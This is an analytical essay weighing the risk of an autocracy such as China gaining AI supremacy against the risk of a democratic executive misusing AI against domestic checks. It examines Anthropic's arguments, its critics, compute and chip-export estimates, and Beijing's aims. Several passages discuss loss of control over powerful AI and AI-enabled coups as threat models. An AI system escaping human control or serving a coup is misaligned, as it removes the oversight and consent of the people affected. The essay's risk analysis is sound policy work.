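# Authoritarian AI Supremacy or Domestic Executive Misuse: How to Weigh the Two Risks

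## The disagreement and the two dangers compared

Frontier AI models, the most capable systems at a given time, have obvious uses for armies and intelligence services. A handful of American companies build the best of them and have to decide whether to give a democratic government their strongest models, and on what terms. Two fears bear on the decision. One is that an autocracy, most likely China, will get ahead in AI while democracies hesitate, and then dictate to other countries. The other is that an elected government will use the same systems against the institutions meant to restrain it.

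Authoritarian AI supremacy means that an autocracy leads in AI by enough to set terms for other countries. Domestic executive misuse means that the executive of a democracy uses AI to weaken or escape the checks on its power: the courts, the legislature, elections, the press, the civil service, and officials' lawful refusal to carry out orders.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has faced the choice most publicly. Scientific American reports that Claude was the first large language model known to run inside classified systems, on a platform that the contractor Palantir provided in late 2024. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, its founders wrote a letter for the prospectus, which Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026) summarises. The founders list intelligence collection among the company's work for governments and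 warn that authoritarian governments may use AI to build surveillance states and make themselves much harder to dislodge.

Most of the conflict has been over terms of use. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out early in 2026 because Anthropic forbids the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded them for "all lawful purposes". Those positions are further apart than they sound, because much surveillance is lawful. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out in a statement quoted in Mint's *Anthropic’s warning raises urgent questions about the use of AI* that the US government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI can assemble those records into a picture of anyone's life. Prohibitions are also hard to write. Emelia Probasco, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told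 Scientific American that a phrase like "illegal surveillance of Americans" only seems simple. A developer therefore has at least three options, each of which affects the two dangers differently: refusing to supply its models, supplying them with its own prohibitions, or supplying them for any lawful use.

### The developers' case

The fullest published argument for supplying democracies comes from Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) and Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China. Their argument has seven premises.

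1. Far more capable AI may arrive within a few years. By "powerful AI" Amodei means a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, which its owner can run in millions of copies. He thought it could be one or two years away, or considerably further. *2028* expects it by the year in its title.
2. Autocrats have always depended on people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes balk. Powerful AI could do the watching and the enforcing instead.
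3. A lead in AI turns into power abroad. Each generation of AI helps to build the next, so the country in front may pull further away, and countries without comparable systems could not defend themselves.
4. The Chinese Communist Party (CCP) is the autocracy most likely to gain such a lead. It governs the only country besides the United States with well-resourced laboratories chasing the frontier, and it already runs a high-tech surveillance state.
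5. Only comparable AI can protect a democracy, and if democracies stopped building it, autocracies would carry on.
6. Elected governments are the better holders of this power. They have safeguards against turning their armies and spies inward, such as the Fourth Amendment and the Posse Comitatus Act in the United States.
7. Democracies can set limits firm enough to contain the abuse that remains possible at home.

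Amodei concludes that democracies should not sell chips, chip-making tools or datacenters to the CCP, and that companies should supply democratic defence and intelligence agencies within limits. *2028* calls for a frontier lead (how far one country's best models are ahead of another's) of 12 to 24 months. To get there, Washington would close loopholes in its export controls and stop distillation, in which a laboratory trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities. The paper expects a continuing contest over who shapes the rules for AI, rather than a race with a finish line.

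Amodei sees danger at home as well as abroad. He ranks the actors by their access to AI, their existing political power and their record of repression. The CCP comes first. Democracies that are competitive in AI come second, because so few people are needed to run AI tools that a government could get around its safeguards, some of which, he notes, are already eroding in some democracies. Non-democratic countries with large datacenters come third, since they could seize the datacenters even though they cannot build frontier models. AI companies, including his own, come last. He compares democracies armed with AI to an immune system, which defends the body but occasionally attacks it.

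Amodei's rule for managing the second danger is that democracies should use AI for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". The rule clearly excludes mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, both of which Amodei calls entirely illegitimate. It helps much less with weapons, because the same drone army that could defend Taiwan could also occupy the capital of the country that owns it. Amodei recognises this and says his main fear is too few "fingers on the button", meaning that one person or a handful could operate such an army without anyone else's cooperation. He asks for extreme care with these weapons and perhaps for oversight by branches of government other than the executive.

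*2028* has no section on misuse by democracies, partly because its scope is export controls. But this means that the company's most detailed case for a large American lead does not discuss what an American president might do with that lead.

### Which premises the critics deny

The critics disagree with one another about as much as they disagree with Amodei, and some of them accept most of his argument.

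Premises 1 and 3, on timing and on the power that a lead brings, drew the most detailed reply. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, answered the May paper about two weeks after it appeared, in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He distrusts the paper's date, noting that in January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and by the following year the company was writing about 2028. His larger objection is about diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy or an army. *2028* claims that a regime could field a new military capability within weeks. Ding has studied the history of more than ten general-purpose technologies, and all of them spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armed forces, and it mattered most in communication, transport and logistics. He also denies that China would adopt AI faster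 than the United States, noting that the share of businesses using cloud computing is half as large in China.

If Ding is right, a year's lead in model quality gives a country much less power than the developers suppose. Export controls look worse too, because China has time over a decade to build its own chip industry. Ding also calls it a big leap from China keeping pace in AI to entrenched repression around the world, and objects that the paper offers only two futures.

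It is hard to say how far the history applies to AI. Ding grants that AI might differ from electricity if it speeds up its own development. His evidence against that possibility is slim: a software project at OpenAI in which three engineers for a time spent every Friday cleaning up after the AI. Slow diffusion would also not protect everyone equally, because sorting through records doesn't require the factories and doctrine that re-equipping an army does. In Mali, a single consultant working for the national security authorities used Claude to create a data-collection system, according to an Anthropic threat report covered in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). If that case is typical, AI may reach the secret police well before it transforms the army.

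Max Tegmark, a researcher at MIT, disputes an assumption behind all seven premises, that whoever builds powerful AI will control it. (Amodei treats loss of control as a separate risk.) Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* (2024), which criticizes an earlier version of the same strategy, distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes. He considers AI a suicide race because researchers are closer to building human-level AI than to knowing how to control it. In response to premise 5, he argues that autocracies may race, but that an American race virtually guarantees a Chinese one, and that both sides will then cut corners on safety. He proposes instead "tool AI", meaning systems that people can control and that serve specific goals, under binding national safety standards.

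None of this concerns a president misusing AI. If Tegmark is right, it hardly matters whether Washington or Beijing builds the systems first, and comparing the two dangers makes sense only if we assume that humans stay in control of them.

Premise 4 treats autocracy as a threat to other countries. Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* disputes this connection, arguing that authoritarianism describes how a state rules at home, and that outsiders should ask whether the state is aggressive. Amodei himself writes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression by the CCP. The essay also faults him for leaving out the security dilemma, in which one country arms for defence, its rival sees a threat and arms in turn, and the two may end up in a war that neither needed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, adds that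 the United States is presumably the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others. He still supports the ban on chip sales to China without reservation, which shows that one can reject the adversarial framing and keep the policy.

Mowshowitz raises a stronger objection to premise 6, that elected governments are the better holders of powerful AI. He argues that democracies have tended to win because states needed their people to run the economy, come up with new ideas, serve in the army and carry out policy. Once AI does those things, he argues, democracy loses this support by default, whichever country is ahead. Amodei partly agrees, writing in the economic part of his essay that democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the population, and that the social contract may fail when people lose that leverage. But he does not apply this point to his ranking of threats,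 where it would weaken the assumption that today's democracies will still be democracies when they hold the most powerful systems.

The Pentagon dispute is about premise 7, that limits will hold. Transformer's *The DoD fight is about much more than Anthropic*, from February 2026, argues that the US government of the day would not use the technology responsibly under an "all lawful use" clause, though it does not contest the danger from China. It cites subpoenas that the Department of Homeland Security had just sent to Google, Reddit, Meta and Discord for information on users who had criticised ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. Subpoenas need no AI, so they are little evidence of capability, but they are evidence of a willingness to misuse power, and the premise depends on the government lacking that willingness. Transformer concludes that companies must defend civil liberties themselves,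 and reports that xAI had already accepted the clause.

That would leave private firms to maintain the limits, and Anthropic has critics on the left and the right who doubt that it can. Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) observes that Richard Fontaine, one of the four trustees of the body that will choose most of the company's board, runs the Center for a New American Security, a leading national security think tank. Amodei thanks Fontaine for comments on drafts of his essay. In The American Conservative, Jack Poulson points to the company's partnership with Palantir. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that others pointed to a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Such ties are a reason to check the argument closely, but they cannot show that any premise is false. They also have to be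 weighed against the roughly $200 million in direct contracts that, according to Mint, the company gave up by keeping its two prohibitions.

### The need for willing people

Amodei and many of his critics start from the observation that rulers need people, such as clerks, informers, policemen and soldiers, to carry out their orders. This limits rulers' power, because there are only so many such people and some of them will refuse, stall or leak.

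Alex Randall, a former adviser to Britain's Ministry of Defence, illustrates the limit of numbers with East Germany in a critique reported by Freedom Bunker. The Stasi, its secret police, held files on about one in three East Germans, far more material than its officers could read. AI removes that limit because software can do the reading. The limit of willingness disappears when machines can also act on what they have read. The first change is further along. Governments already use AI to process surveillance data, whereas Amodei notes that most of the weapons in use in Ukraine are not yet fully autonomous.

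This mechanism does not depend on a country's constitution. According to Platformer, if Anthropic had given in to the Pentagon, the law would not have stopped the department from using Claude to build the kind of system that Amodei fears from autocrats. Countries do differ in what other checks they have. An official's refusal is one of several checks in a working democracy, but it may be nearly the only one in a one-party state. AI would therefore remove less of the total restraint in Washington than in Beijing, but Washington also has more to lose.

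### Two ladders of outcomes

Each danger covers a range of outcomes, and people who argue about them often have different points of the range in mind. Authoritarian AI supremacy lies partway up a ladder that begins well short of it:

1. Near-parity. The autocracy's best models trail by a few months. It uses them to police its own population, to strengthen its hackers and to sell cheap systems abroad, but it cannot set terms. This is roughly the bad scenario in *2028*.
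2. A temporary lead. The autocracy gets some capability first, for instance a model that finds and combines software vulnerabilities on its own, and exploits it before others catch up.
3. Supremacy. The lead is broad and lasting enough for the autocracy to set terms for other countries, on trade and technical rules or on territory.
4. Decisive strategic advantage. No rival or coalition could resist it.
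5. Global dominance with lock-in, a political order that has become close to impossible to remove from inside or outside. Amodei speaks of a "global totalitarian dictatorship".

One bad outcome does not require an autocracy to lead in AI. Amodei warns that the world could divide into autocratic spheres, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with no bloc able to defeat the others and each government safe from revolt by its own people. An autocracy might be able to prevent revolt with near-frontier models, so a policy that keeps the United States six or even eighteen months ahead might do nothing for the people living under such a government.

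Domestic executive misuse starts lower and closer to home:

1. Monitoring critics. The government uses AI to find and follow people who oppose it. Three American labour unions alleged in a lawsuit of October 2025, which Platformer describes, that two federal departments were already doing so.
2. Pressure. Officials act on the results, with selective investigations, lost jobs or visas, and propaganda that AI tailors to the individual. Some critics fall silent.
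3. Executive aggrandizement, the step-by-step weakening of checks by an elected leader without an open coup. Courts, legislature and press still exist but restrain him less each year.
4. Escape. Judges rule against the executive and officials refuse its orders, and it makes no difference, because AI systems do the work.
5. Permanent rule. Elections no longer remove the leader or his chosen successors, and the order has locked in.

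A leader can skip rungs on the ladder. An AI-enabled coup, in which AI does work that once needed many willing people, could go from the bottom to the fourth rung in days. Reaching one rung also does not mean that the next will follow, since many governments have spied on their critics and then lost an election.

Each risk covers a range of outcomes that differ in both probability and severity, so comparing the worst outcome of one with the mildest outcome of the other is a mistake. Someone who weighs Chinese world domination against a batch of subpoenas will supply the Pentagon with anything it asks for, while someone who weighs permanent dictatorship in America against a slightly narrower frontier lead will supply nothing. The mildest outcomes are already happening or close to it, but the worst depend on premises about powerful AI that nobody has been able to test.

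The two dangers also have the same worst outcome, an autocracy with AI supremacy. If the United States builds the commanding lead that *2028* recommends and a president then escapes the checks on his power, the result would be the kind of regime the lead was meant to prevent. A larger lead therefore protects against a foreign autocrat but also makes a domestic one more dangerous.

### States, governments and other countries

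"America" and "China" can each mean a state, which lasts for generations, or the government running it, which may last four years. *2028* distinguishes the CCP from the Chinese people, but writes of "democracies" and "America" as though it made no difference who held office. Transformer's complaint is about one administration, so the two can both be right. An American state with regular elections may be a far safer holder of powerful AI over fifty years than a one-party state, even if a particular president may be a dangerous customer this year. The distinction also affects contracts, because a system that an agency builds under a cautious government stays in place for the next one.

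Autocracies other than China also matter to the comparison. The surveillance operations that Axios described had links to the governments of Mali and Iran as well as China's, and neither Mali nor Iran has any prospect of leading in AI. Their operations are examples of repression at home with tools developed elsewhere, a danger that Amodei's third tier covers. A frontier lead over China would not reduce that danger unless the leader also controlled who could use its models. Anthropic's prospectus mentions work for US allies, whose executives could also misuse AI, though different courts and constitutions would constrain them. If an ally buys American models, its own safety also depends in part on who governs in Washington.

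### What has to be estimated

Anyone making the supply decision needs to estimate how likely an autocracy is to reach AI supremacy within a stated period, and how likely that supremacy is to become locked in. They also need to estimate how likely an elected executive is to use AI against the checks on its power, and how likely that misuse is to become permanent. Finally, they need to estimate the severity of each outcome, which depends on how many people it would harm, how badly and for how long.

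Even good estimates of all these would not settle the matter, because a company chooses only whether to sign a contract, which changes each risk by some amount, possibly a very small one. That change is the contract's marginal effect, which is distinct from the size of the risk. The Chinese threat could be enormous, and a contract could still do almost nothing about it, for example if a competitor would supply a similar model the next day. The same is true of the danger at home.

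The marginal effects can be used to calculate a break-even ratio, which is how many times worse one outcome must be than the other for the choice to come out even. A person who cannot say exactly how bad either outcome would be may still be confident that the true ratio is above or below that figure. The estimates will also need revising as events occur, and the size of each revision depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. For example, a president's defiance of a court order should raise the estimate of domestic misuse only to the extent that leaders trying to escape checks on their power defy courts more often than other leaders do.

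## How likely an authoritarian state is to lead in AI

China is the only autocracy with laboratories near the AI frontier, so for now the chance of authoritarian AI supremacy depends mostly on China. The starting point for an estimate is the current gap between Chinese and American models. The other factors are whether China has the chips, money, electricity and researchers to close that gap, what shortcuts it can take, and how much its government wants to close it.

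### The gap in months

Analysts usually express the distance between Chinese and American models as a time lag. They take the best Chinese model's score on a test and look up when an American model first reached it. If a Chinese model scores 70 in September and an American one first scored 70 in March, the lag is six months. Where no earlier model matches the score, they can divide the difference in points by the number of points the frontier gains each month.

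Estimates of how far a laboratory lags depend on the quality of the tests used. A laboratory will look closer to the frontier than it is if it tunes its model for popular benchmarks, or if it trains the model on a stronger model's answers and the model picks up few skills beyond those the test covers. Measuring the gap in months can also mislead, because when progress speeds up, a constant lag of six months means a growing difference in ability.

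These four sources all put American AI ahead of Chinese AI, though estimates of the gap vary. The UK AI Security Institute has put two Chinese open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks, the only area that estimate covers. For models in general, Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that American systems were at least several months ahead, but called such estimates uncertain. Alvin Graylin, who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China, gives a gap of two to three months, down from 12 to 14, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. He doesn't name the test behind his figure, so it deserves less weight. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes a clear American lead on benchmarks ranging from mathematics to long tasks that models carry out by themselves.

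Some published estimates measure how far open models lag behind closed ones, which is easily mistaken for China's lag behind the United States. Chinese laboratories make many of the best open models, but American companies release open models as well, and ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. According to Anthropic, other Chinese laboratories have also begun to hold back their best work. A Chinese developer may therefore be nearer the frontier than its best downloadable model suggests. The gap between the countries can also be wider than public models suggest, because American companies don't release everything they have. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model that finds and combines software vulnerabilities on its own, only to selected partners.

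### Chips, money, power and people

The United States has a large advantage in chips, and outsiders can measure it. Anthropic writes in *2028* that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce 4% as much aggregate computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. Those numbers come from Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis that combines the two companies' roadmaps with estimates of how many chips each will make. They are his aggressive case, in which Huawei makes two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, starting from a 2025 output double the highest public estimate. In his median case, Huawei produces under 3% as much computing power as Nvidia, falling to 1% by 2027, which would make Anthropic's argument look slightly stronger.

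Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has since re-estimated the 2026 figure from the supply of memory chips and got nearly the same result. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips with the combined power of 880,000 H100s (a 2022 Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit). Nvidia's output is equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output is therefore just under 4% of Nvidia's, and only 6% even at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals.

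Neither percentage measures China's share of the world's computing power, since both leave out smuggled chips, rented chips and those that Chinese companies installed in earlier years, and Nvidia has customers in many countries besides the United States. The other figure in *2028*, an elevenfold American advantage in compute, is closer to a national comparison. But it is a forecast that assumes Washington tightens its controls, and Anthropic credits it to "one study" without naming the study in its text.

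Other published ratios range from 3 to 1 to 49 to 1. They come from three think tank publications (CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) and IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025)) and one from a forecasting group (AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*). The range is wide because they count different things.

| American advantage | What it counts | Source |
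|---|---|---|
| about 3 to 1 | AI chips at the end of 2025, weak and strong alike | CSIS |
| about 5 to 1 | Shares of the world's AI compute (China 15%; by subtraction, 75% for the US) | AI Futures Project |
| about 10 to 1 | Total compute capacity in 2025 | RAND |
| about 11 to 1 | Expected compute if Washington tightens its controls | Anthropic |
| about 25 to 1 | Nvidia's output against Huawei's in 2026 | Epoch AI |
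| 21 to 1, up to 49 to 1 | New compute from 2026 production, with no exports to China and no smuggling | IFP |

The ratios tend to be higher for what factories are adding than for what the two countries already own, which would suggest that the American advantage is growing. But the AI Futures Project expects China's share to stay about the same through 2027, because it assumes that smuggling will continue and Chinese production will rise.

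A ratio like this can be turned into a rough lag. McGuire puts the growth in computing power behind frontier training runs at 4.2 times a year since 2018. Suppose that compute were the only thing that mattered, and that each country put the same share of its chips into its largest run. A country with R times less compute would then trail by

log R / log 4.2 years.

For R = 10, the implied lag is 19 months. Reported lags are less than half as long. A six-month lag would correspond to an R of only about 2.

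Chinese laboratories are doing much better than one would expect from their chips alone, for several possible reasons. A laboratory needs only enough chips for one big training run, and much of America's compute serves customers or is split among competing companies. Following also takes fewer resources than leading, because the follower knows which ideas worked. Chinese developers have also found ways to make their models more efficient. In written testimony to a House committee, Brookings fellow Kyle Chan described several, including a DeepSeek design that reduces the computing and memory needed for attention, the mechanism a model uses to relate the words in a text to one another. Chinese developers tend to publish such methods, so American laboratories can use them too, and the methods help China keep up without giving it much of a lead. The remaining reasons are the shortcuts around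 export controls.

The United States leads in capital almost as much as it does in chips. According to Brookings, Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent roughly $80 billion in 2025 alone. The gap is wider among smaller companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. McGuire thinks Chinese cloud companies spend little mainly because they cannot get chips. If so, capital is not a separate handicap, and they would spend more as soon as they could get chips. Anthropic disagrees and counts a lack of revenue and capital as a second weakness.

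China has the advantage in electricity and talent. Graylin notes that it adds more generating capacity each year than the rest of the world combined, and that about half of the world's AI researchers grew up and studied there. McGuire, who wants stricter controls, concedes that China equals or surpasses the United States in every input except computing power. Abundant electricity is of little use without chips, but it would become a large advantage if chip supply stopped being the bottleneck.

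### Shortcuts around the chip shortage

Smuggling is the crudest of them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, or about a third of the country's computing power. The range is wide because investigators see only the schemes that are exposed. Indictments and press reports alone account for nearly 300,000. In one case, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. By the formula above, losing a third of its compute would lengthen China's lag by three to four months.

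Renting chips is harder to stop, because much of it is legal. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which is legal because US law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. The law may be changing. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* says export controls have begun to cover remote cloud services, and adds that in 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models.

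A Chinese laboratory can distil an American model without smuggling or renting chips. It opens accounts with the developer, and in the cases that Anthropic describes, laboratories opened thousands under false names. A former ByteDance researcher called distillation a shortcut that spares Chinese companies the work of building their own data pipelines. Graylin doubts that it explains much of China's progress. He writes that most laboratories distil one another's models and that researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers. These views are compatible, since a laboratory can be good at research and still save money by copying. Anthropic's paper gives both explanations, praising Chinese talent and blaming distillation.

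How much distillation contributes matters less to the question of supremacy than one would think from the dispute over it. A model that learns from a stronger one can get closer to its level, but once it catches up it has nothing left to copy. Distillation could therefore keep China a few months behind for years without ever putting it ahead. Smuggled and rented chips have a similar limit, because China's rivals design the chips and the rivals' own laboratories get the newest ones first.

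American policy on licensed chip sales to China has loosened. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, the best chip of its previous generation, after refusing to allow sales of the B30A, a version of the current one. The Institute for Progress (IFP) had estimated that selling the B30A would shrink the American advantage in new compute from 31 to 1 to less than 4 to 1. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences case by case for chips up to the performance of the H200. IFP (2026) calculates that the rule could let through about a million chips, with around four times as much computing power as China could manufacture that year. With unlimited sales, by IFP's earlier estimate, the American advantage in new compute could fall as low as 1.2 to 1, and Chinese laboratories could build training systems as capable as American ones for about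 50% more.

Those estimates compare a single year's production, and the effect is smaller relative to all the computing power China already has. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* put that total at 2.5 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents in the spring of 2026. An H200 has about the processing power of an H100, so a million of them would add nearly 40% and shorten the lag by just under three months. Three million, the number McGuire fears, would shorten it by about six months.

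Beijing limits imports of American AI chips even when Washington permits their sale. In 2025, Chinese regulators had already banned two Nvidia chips weaker than the H200 to help domestic makers. McGuire took this for a negotiating tactic, and IFP expected Chinese companies to buy H200s in volume because no domestic chip could match them. Instead, Beijing required companies to get approval for each purchase. Graylin, writing in the spring of 2026, cited remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggesting that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s in China. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that shipments had stalled while Huawei's AI chip revenue was heading from $7.5 billion to $12 billion. By then, permitting H200 sales had given China very little of the computing power American analysts expected, in large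 part because of the Chinese government's restrictions.

That leaves domestic chipmaking, the only route that could take China past the United States without American help. The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Huawei has been drawing partly on stockpiles of foreign memory. Epoch estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Similarly, David Feith of the Hudson Institute told Congress in June 2026 that Huawei was likely to make 1% to 2% as much AI computing power as the United States that year.

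SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives a more optimistic forecast for China. It forecasts that SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, will raise its advanced capacity from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, enough for tens of millions of Huawei processor dies a year if SMIC made nothing else. But Huawei also needs memory to turn those dies into finished chips. According to McGuire, SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could make 1.5 million dies in 2025 but complete only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked enough memory.

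China will probably ease the memory shortage. Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory will grow from about threefold to ninefold over the same period, because SMIC cannot buy the machines that print the finest circuits. Epoch doesn't expect Chinese versions of those machines until after 2030. Huawei hopes to get around the problem by stacking layers of circuitry, but its first AI chip of that kind is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's. China therefore seems much less likely to lead if the decisive period falls in the 2020s than if it falls in the late 2030s. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts a continued American lead, also thinks a later takeoff would favour China.

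### What Beijing is trying to build

How likely a state is to lead in AI depends on its aims as well as its inputs. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), examines whether the Chinese government is racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), as many Americans assume. AGI usually means AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work. The report considers four interpretations and finds that the truth is a mix of them all and still developing. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's, and CNAS thinks it might never do so. This view is unlikely to reflect softness on China, since CNAS also recommends that Washington prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China gets there first.

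Other analysts read the same Chinese documents in opposite ways. The clearest example is the AI+ initiative of August 2025, a national plan to spread AI through industry and public services. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that the plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* says the plan made targets linked to AGI national policy. The word "linked" lets an analyst count a goal as a step towards AGI even when the planners never mention AGI. The Chinese term for AGI is also ambiguous, because it can mean "general-purpose AI", a much less ambitious idea. China's Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, does use the term, but only in a promise to "explore development paths" towards it.

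In a speech quoted in AEI's *China's AI Strategy*, Xi Jinping stressed integrating AI with manufacturing and upgrading traditional sectors. But China's scientists have their own goals. Earlier research from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, listed alongside its *China's Embodied AI*, found that Chinese scientific papers support the country's public claim to be working towards AGI. Several of China's senior scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and expect it to require a body that can act in the physical world. Observers who count only giant data centres could miss such a programme.

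What a government does is better evidence than its vocabulary. Transformer notes that Beijing has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led sprint would almost certainly need. Holding up H200 purchases is even more telling. A government that expected AGI to decide the balance of power within two years would probably take every good chip on offer. Beijing behaved like a government preparing for a long contest in which dependence on American suppliers is the bigger danger. (It may also have feared that Washington would change its mind.)

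The Chinese government's weak intent makes China less likely to take the lead, though perhaps by less than one would expect. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all talked of pursuing AGI, and companies can reach the frontier without a government plan. Graylin says that neither government knew much about what DeepSeek was doing before January 2025. Intentions can also change within a week, much faster than the decade or more it takes to build a chip industry.

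### Leading without the best model

Graylin mainly argues that Washington measures the wrong thing. He expects models to become a cheap commodity, and points to Chinese models from early 2026 that performed within a few percent of the best American ones at about a tenth of the price. The advantage would then go to whoever deploys AI most widely. China installs 54% of the world's industrial robots, and users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise says Chinese companies are competing in a different way, although it adds that they are also rushing to build world-class models.

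Graylin's military example is the most persuasive. American forces can wait over 12 months for permission to use a model on classified work, and he cites reports that they planned recent operations against Iran with a version of Claude that was 20 months old. A delay that long would use up all of a 12-month lead before any officer had worked with the better model.

RAND agrees that benchmarks mislead but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. It compares AI systems to virtual employees. The number an economy can employ depends on its chips, so a country with ten times the compute can field about ten times as many, even if its rival's models are equally good. Wide adoption needs compute too. Jeffrey Ding's figures also suggest that Graylin overrates China's readiness to adopt AI, since cloud computing is half as common in Chinese businesses as in American ones.

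Which of them is right depends on what the AI is used for. Writing software, analysing intelligence and doing research all use computing power, so the American advantage holds there. Running factories and making drones depend much more on industrial capacity, where China starts ahead. An autocracy with slightly worse models and many more factories might become the stronger military power, and Anthropic accepts that adopting AI faster could outweigh having less intelligent models.

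Cheap exports could also give Beijing influence over the countries that build on Chinese systems, but that influence falls well short of supremacy because customers who can buy elsewhere can bargain. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* says that China has a protected home market and vast production capacity but needs foreign customers to profit from them.

### The race narrative and the 12-to-24-month lead

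Critics also doubt the usual picture of the AI race because the people who promote it profit from it. Transformer traces the American fear of losing to China to 2017, when China's State Council set the goal of world leadership in AI by 2030. That year, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars in government funding. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competitors in 2018, when it was questioning him about Facebook's handling of personal data. Palantir and Scale AI used the same warning to argue for a larger military AI budget, and both won large Pentagon contracts.

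After 2021 the narrative included a theory about AGI. Officials in the Biden administration came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate. They imposed sweeping chip controls in October 2022. A commission under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had urged tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and more military spending on AI. In 2024 opponents of a Californian bill that required safety testing warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission on Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times. Transformer discloses that its main funder also supported some of the research groups behind the Biden policy.

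The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) goes further and argues that the real race is among American companies. That fits the evidence on Beijing's intentions fairly well. It also adds urgency to Max Tegmark's warning that an American race would bring on a Chinese one.

But a claim can be useful to a lobbyist and still be true. Anthropic cites competition with China to argue for tighter chip controls and Nvidia cites it to argue for looser ones, so the race narrative is also a poor guide to what a particular lobbyist wants. Anthropic certainly has an interest in rules against distillation, which would protect its products. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* notes that the company published its paper during Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating export controls. Ding, in ChinAI,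 compares the paper's certainty to religious dogma. These are good reasons to check the claim that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, but they don't affect the evidence from Huawei's own roadmap that its planned chips are weak. The claim could be true even if Beijing isn't racing.

The earlier formula gives a rough estimate of what it would take to lengthen a six-month lag. To stretch it to 12 months, Washington would have to halve China's effective compute relative to America's, including China's gains from copying and better methods. To stretch it to 24 months, Washington would have to cut that ratio by a factor of more than eight. Ending all smuggling would cut it by less than half, even if the chips already in China vanished. Ending overseas rentals and large-scale distillation as well might be enough to halve it.

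A 12-month lead therefore looks achievable, if enforcement works much better than it has so far. A 24-month lead needs something more, which Anthropic suggests could be AI that speeds up AI research. That may happen, but it is a prediction about the technology, and no export rule can guarantee it. Anthropic writes only that such a lead "may be possible", which is more cautious than its critics acknowledge.

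### Autocracies that host data centres

The United Arab Emirates, which like China is an authoritarian state, could acquire a sizeable stock of compute without a laboratory that competes with OpenAI or Anthropic. McGuire mentions an American plan to sell the Emirates 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips in 2025. He estimates that these chips have half the computing power of all the AI chips that Huawei made in China that year.

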